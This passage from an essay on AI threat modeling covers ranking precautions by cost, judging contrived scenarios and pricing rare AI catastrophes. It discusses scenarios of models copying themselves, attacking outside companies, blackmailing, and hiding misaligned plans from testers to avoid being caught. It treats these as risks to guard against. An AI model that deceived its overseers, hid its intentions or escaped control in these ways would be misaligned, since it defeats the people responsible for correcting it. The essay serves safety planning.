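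But researchers can easily pick a description that fits after seeing the results, so before testing they should write down what would and would not count as a member of the class. They should then try several members that differ in incidental details, as nostalgebraist did by rewriting the blackmail scenario. If the behaviour disappears when one detail changes, the class was too broad. A class must also be narrow enough to suggest a precaution, which "a model does something bad" is not, because it covers almost any incident.

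### Ranking by plausibility and ranking by cost

Once a developer has a list of scenarios, dealing with the most plausible first can be a serious mistake. The figures below are for an imaginary AI company, with one precaution available for each scenario.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Share of loss the precaution prevents | Yearly cost of precaution | Risk removed per £1 spent |
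|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a customer's data | 20% | £5m | £1m | 40% | £1m | £0.40 |
| A criminal uses a model for a large fraud | 10% | £10m | £1m | 30% | £0.5m | £0.60 |
| A model under test attacks an outside company | 2% | £100m | £2m | 80% | £0.4m | £4.00 |
| A model copies itself to outside computers | 0.1% | £5bn | £5m | 20% | £2m | £0.50 |

Suppose the company has £1 million a year to spend. If it starts with the most plausible scenario, it spends everything on preventing data deletion and reduces its expected loss by £0.4 million. If it starts with the precaution that removes the most risk per pound, it protects its tests and then guards against fraud. Together these cost £0.9 million and reduce its expected loss by £1.9 million.

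Ranking the scenarios by expected loss would also be wrong. The scenario in which a model copies itself accounts for more expected loss than the other three combined, but the available precaution is expensive and does not work very well.

The choice to protect the tests is fairly robust, since that precaution would still come first if the chance of an attack were 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The ranking of the last row is much more sensitive to the estimate. If the chance of a model copying itself were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the precaution against it would remove £5 of risk per pound spent and move to the top of the list. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart, so the company might do best to pay for research that narrows the estimate or finds a cheaper precaution.

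### When contrivance should count

Some scenarios are too contrived to deserve much attention. One good reason to rate a scenario as less plausible is that it needs a coincidence that a competing scenario does not. For example, before Anthropic's hacking incidents, a scenario that required matching company names would have been much less probable than one that required only an open connection and a model willing to attack. Large-deviations theory supports this reasoning, since when a rare outcome happens, it usually happens in the least unlikely way.

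A scenario also loses credibility when its steps contradict each other. Suppose a model deceives every tester for a year because it never reveals its plans, and then fails because it has been describing those plans in messages that the testers read. Either might be possible, but not both for the same model over the same period. More often the steps are in tension, as when a company must be careless enough to leave a model unwatched, yet careful enough to limit its access to one crucial system. An assessor can catch these problems by asking how likely each step is given all the others.

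The other warning sign is that no observation could lower the scenario's probability. Someone who fears that a model is secretly hostile might treat bad behaviour as proof of hostility and good behaviour as proof of cunning. That fear cannot guide anyone, because it would be the same whatever the model did.

However, a careful version of that fear can be tested. Anthropic considered a misaligned model that decides that getting caught is too risky and so does nothing suspicious for many months. The company accepted that good behaviour in important work would not rule this out. It argued that earlier, less capable models would not have been skilled enough to hide such a strategy completely, so some of them should have revealed it.

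The strength of this argument depends on how well models can hide. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model never shows warning signs. Seeing no signs reduces the chance of misalignment to about 0.6 per cent if a misaligned model would show them 95 per cent of the time, but only to about 9 per cent if it would show them 10 per cent of the time. This is why the claim that models are poor at acting covertly is so important to Anthropic's August report. Evidence about that ability could raise or lower the probability of the scenario, so it is reasonable to take the scenario seriously.

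### Writing scenarios and pricing them

The same people often invent scenarios and judge them, and each task can interfere with the other. A group that expects colleagues to laugh at odd ideas will suggest fewer of them, and someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it too convincing. *Dark Speculation* (2025), by Daniel Carpenter, Carson Ezell and colleagues, proposes separating the two.

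Their scheme is meant to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of expecting future disasters to resemble past ones. One group writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing rare losses, then estimate how likely each account is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process can be repeated as people learn more.

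Suppose the underwriters think a scenario would happen once in 2,000 years and cost £4 billion. Its expected cost is £2 million a year. If nobody had written the scenario, the analysis would in effect have counted that cost as zero. The writer therefore does not need to show that a scenario is likely, only to describe it well enough for someone else to estimate its expected cost.

Keeping the groups apart might have helped in some earlier cases. The planners who rejected the hijacking drill in 2001 were judging realism while choosing what to practise, and an adjudicator in Millennium Challenge ruled out a move because he thought it would not have happened in a real war. Separation can reduce this kind of bias, but underwriters do best where they have records of past losses, and for AI catastrophes they have hardly any. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to underwriters' prices as much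 as to a philosopher's estimates.

### Embarrassing mistakes

Looking for strange scenarios can also distract people from simple ones. The AI researcher Andrew Critch ranks AI risks by how embarrassing the mistake behind each would be, and doubts that people always guard against the obvious mistakes. If he is right, threat modelers who assume competent precautions and look only for subtle failures will miss some of the most likely disasters.

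The events of 2026 give his view some support. Leaving a hacking exercise connected to the internet and failing to monitor a capable model were embarrassing mistakes, and both were easy to foresee. His view also fits the current state of AI safeguards, because obvious paths stop causing most disasters only when the barriers on them are very good, and AI developers are still building many of theirs.

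Embarrassment is a rough measure because it reflects how easily someone could have avoided a mistake, not how much harm the mistake would do. Hindsight also makes nearly every mistake look embarrassing, so ranking possible mistakes by embarrassment is useful only if people do it beforehand. The ranking then gives them a list of precautions to check, starting with the ones everybody assumes someone else has taken.

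### Unlimited fears and limited budgets

Many real disasters, such as Concorde and Buncefield, looked far-fetched beforehand, but that does not make any particular far-fetched story likely. Given that a catastrophe has happened, the probabilities of all its possible causes must add up to 100 per cent, so raising one means lowering others. This constraint is a reply to critics who may object that anyone could justify any fear by citing past disasters.

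The objection is harder to answer when the imagined loss is very large. A story that threatens everyone on Earth can have a large expected loss even at a probability of one in a billion, and nobody can show that the probability is lower. One answer is that a person can nearly always invent an equally unlikely story in which the precaution itself causes the catastrophe. Unless evidence or a known mechanism favours one story over the other, neither is a reason to act. Schneier's objection to movie-plot threats still applies to any precaution that works against only one plot.

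A more practical objection is that a company could not afford to act on every odd scenario. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and it paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Pauses like this can also delay research that would make models safer.

But examining a scenario costs much less than guarding against it. Suppose a team can examine an odd scenario for £2,000, and that a useful one leads to a precaution worth £1 million more than it costs. The examinations pay for themselves if at least one scenario in 500 is useful. If the true rate is one in 100, a team that examines 200 scenarios spends £400,000 and can expect to gain £2 million. If the rate is one in 5,000, the team can expect to gain only £40,000 for the same spending and should stop. A team that records how many scenarios prove useful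 will eventually learn which rate is closer to the truth, and can adjust how many it examines each year.
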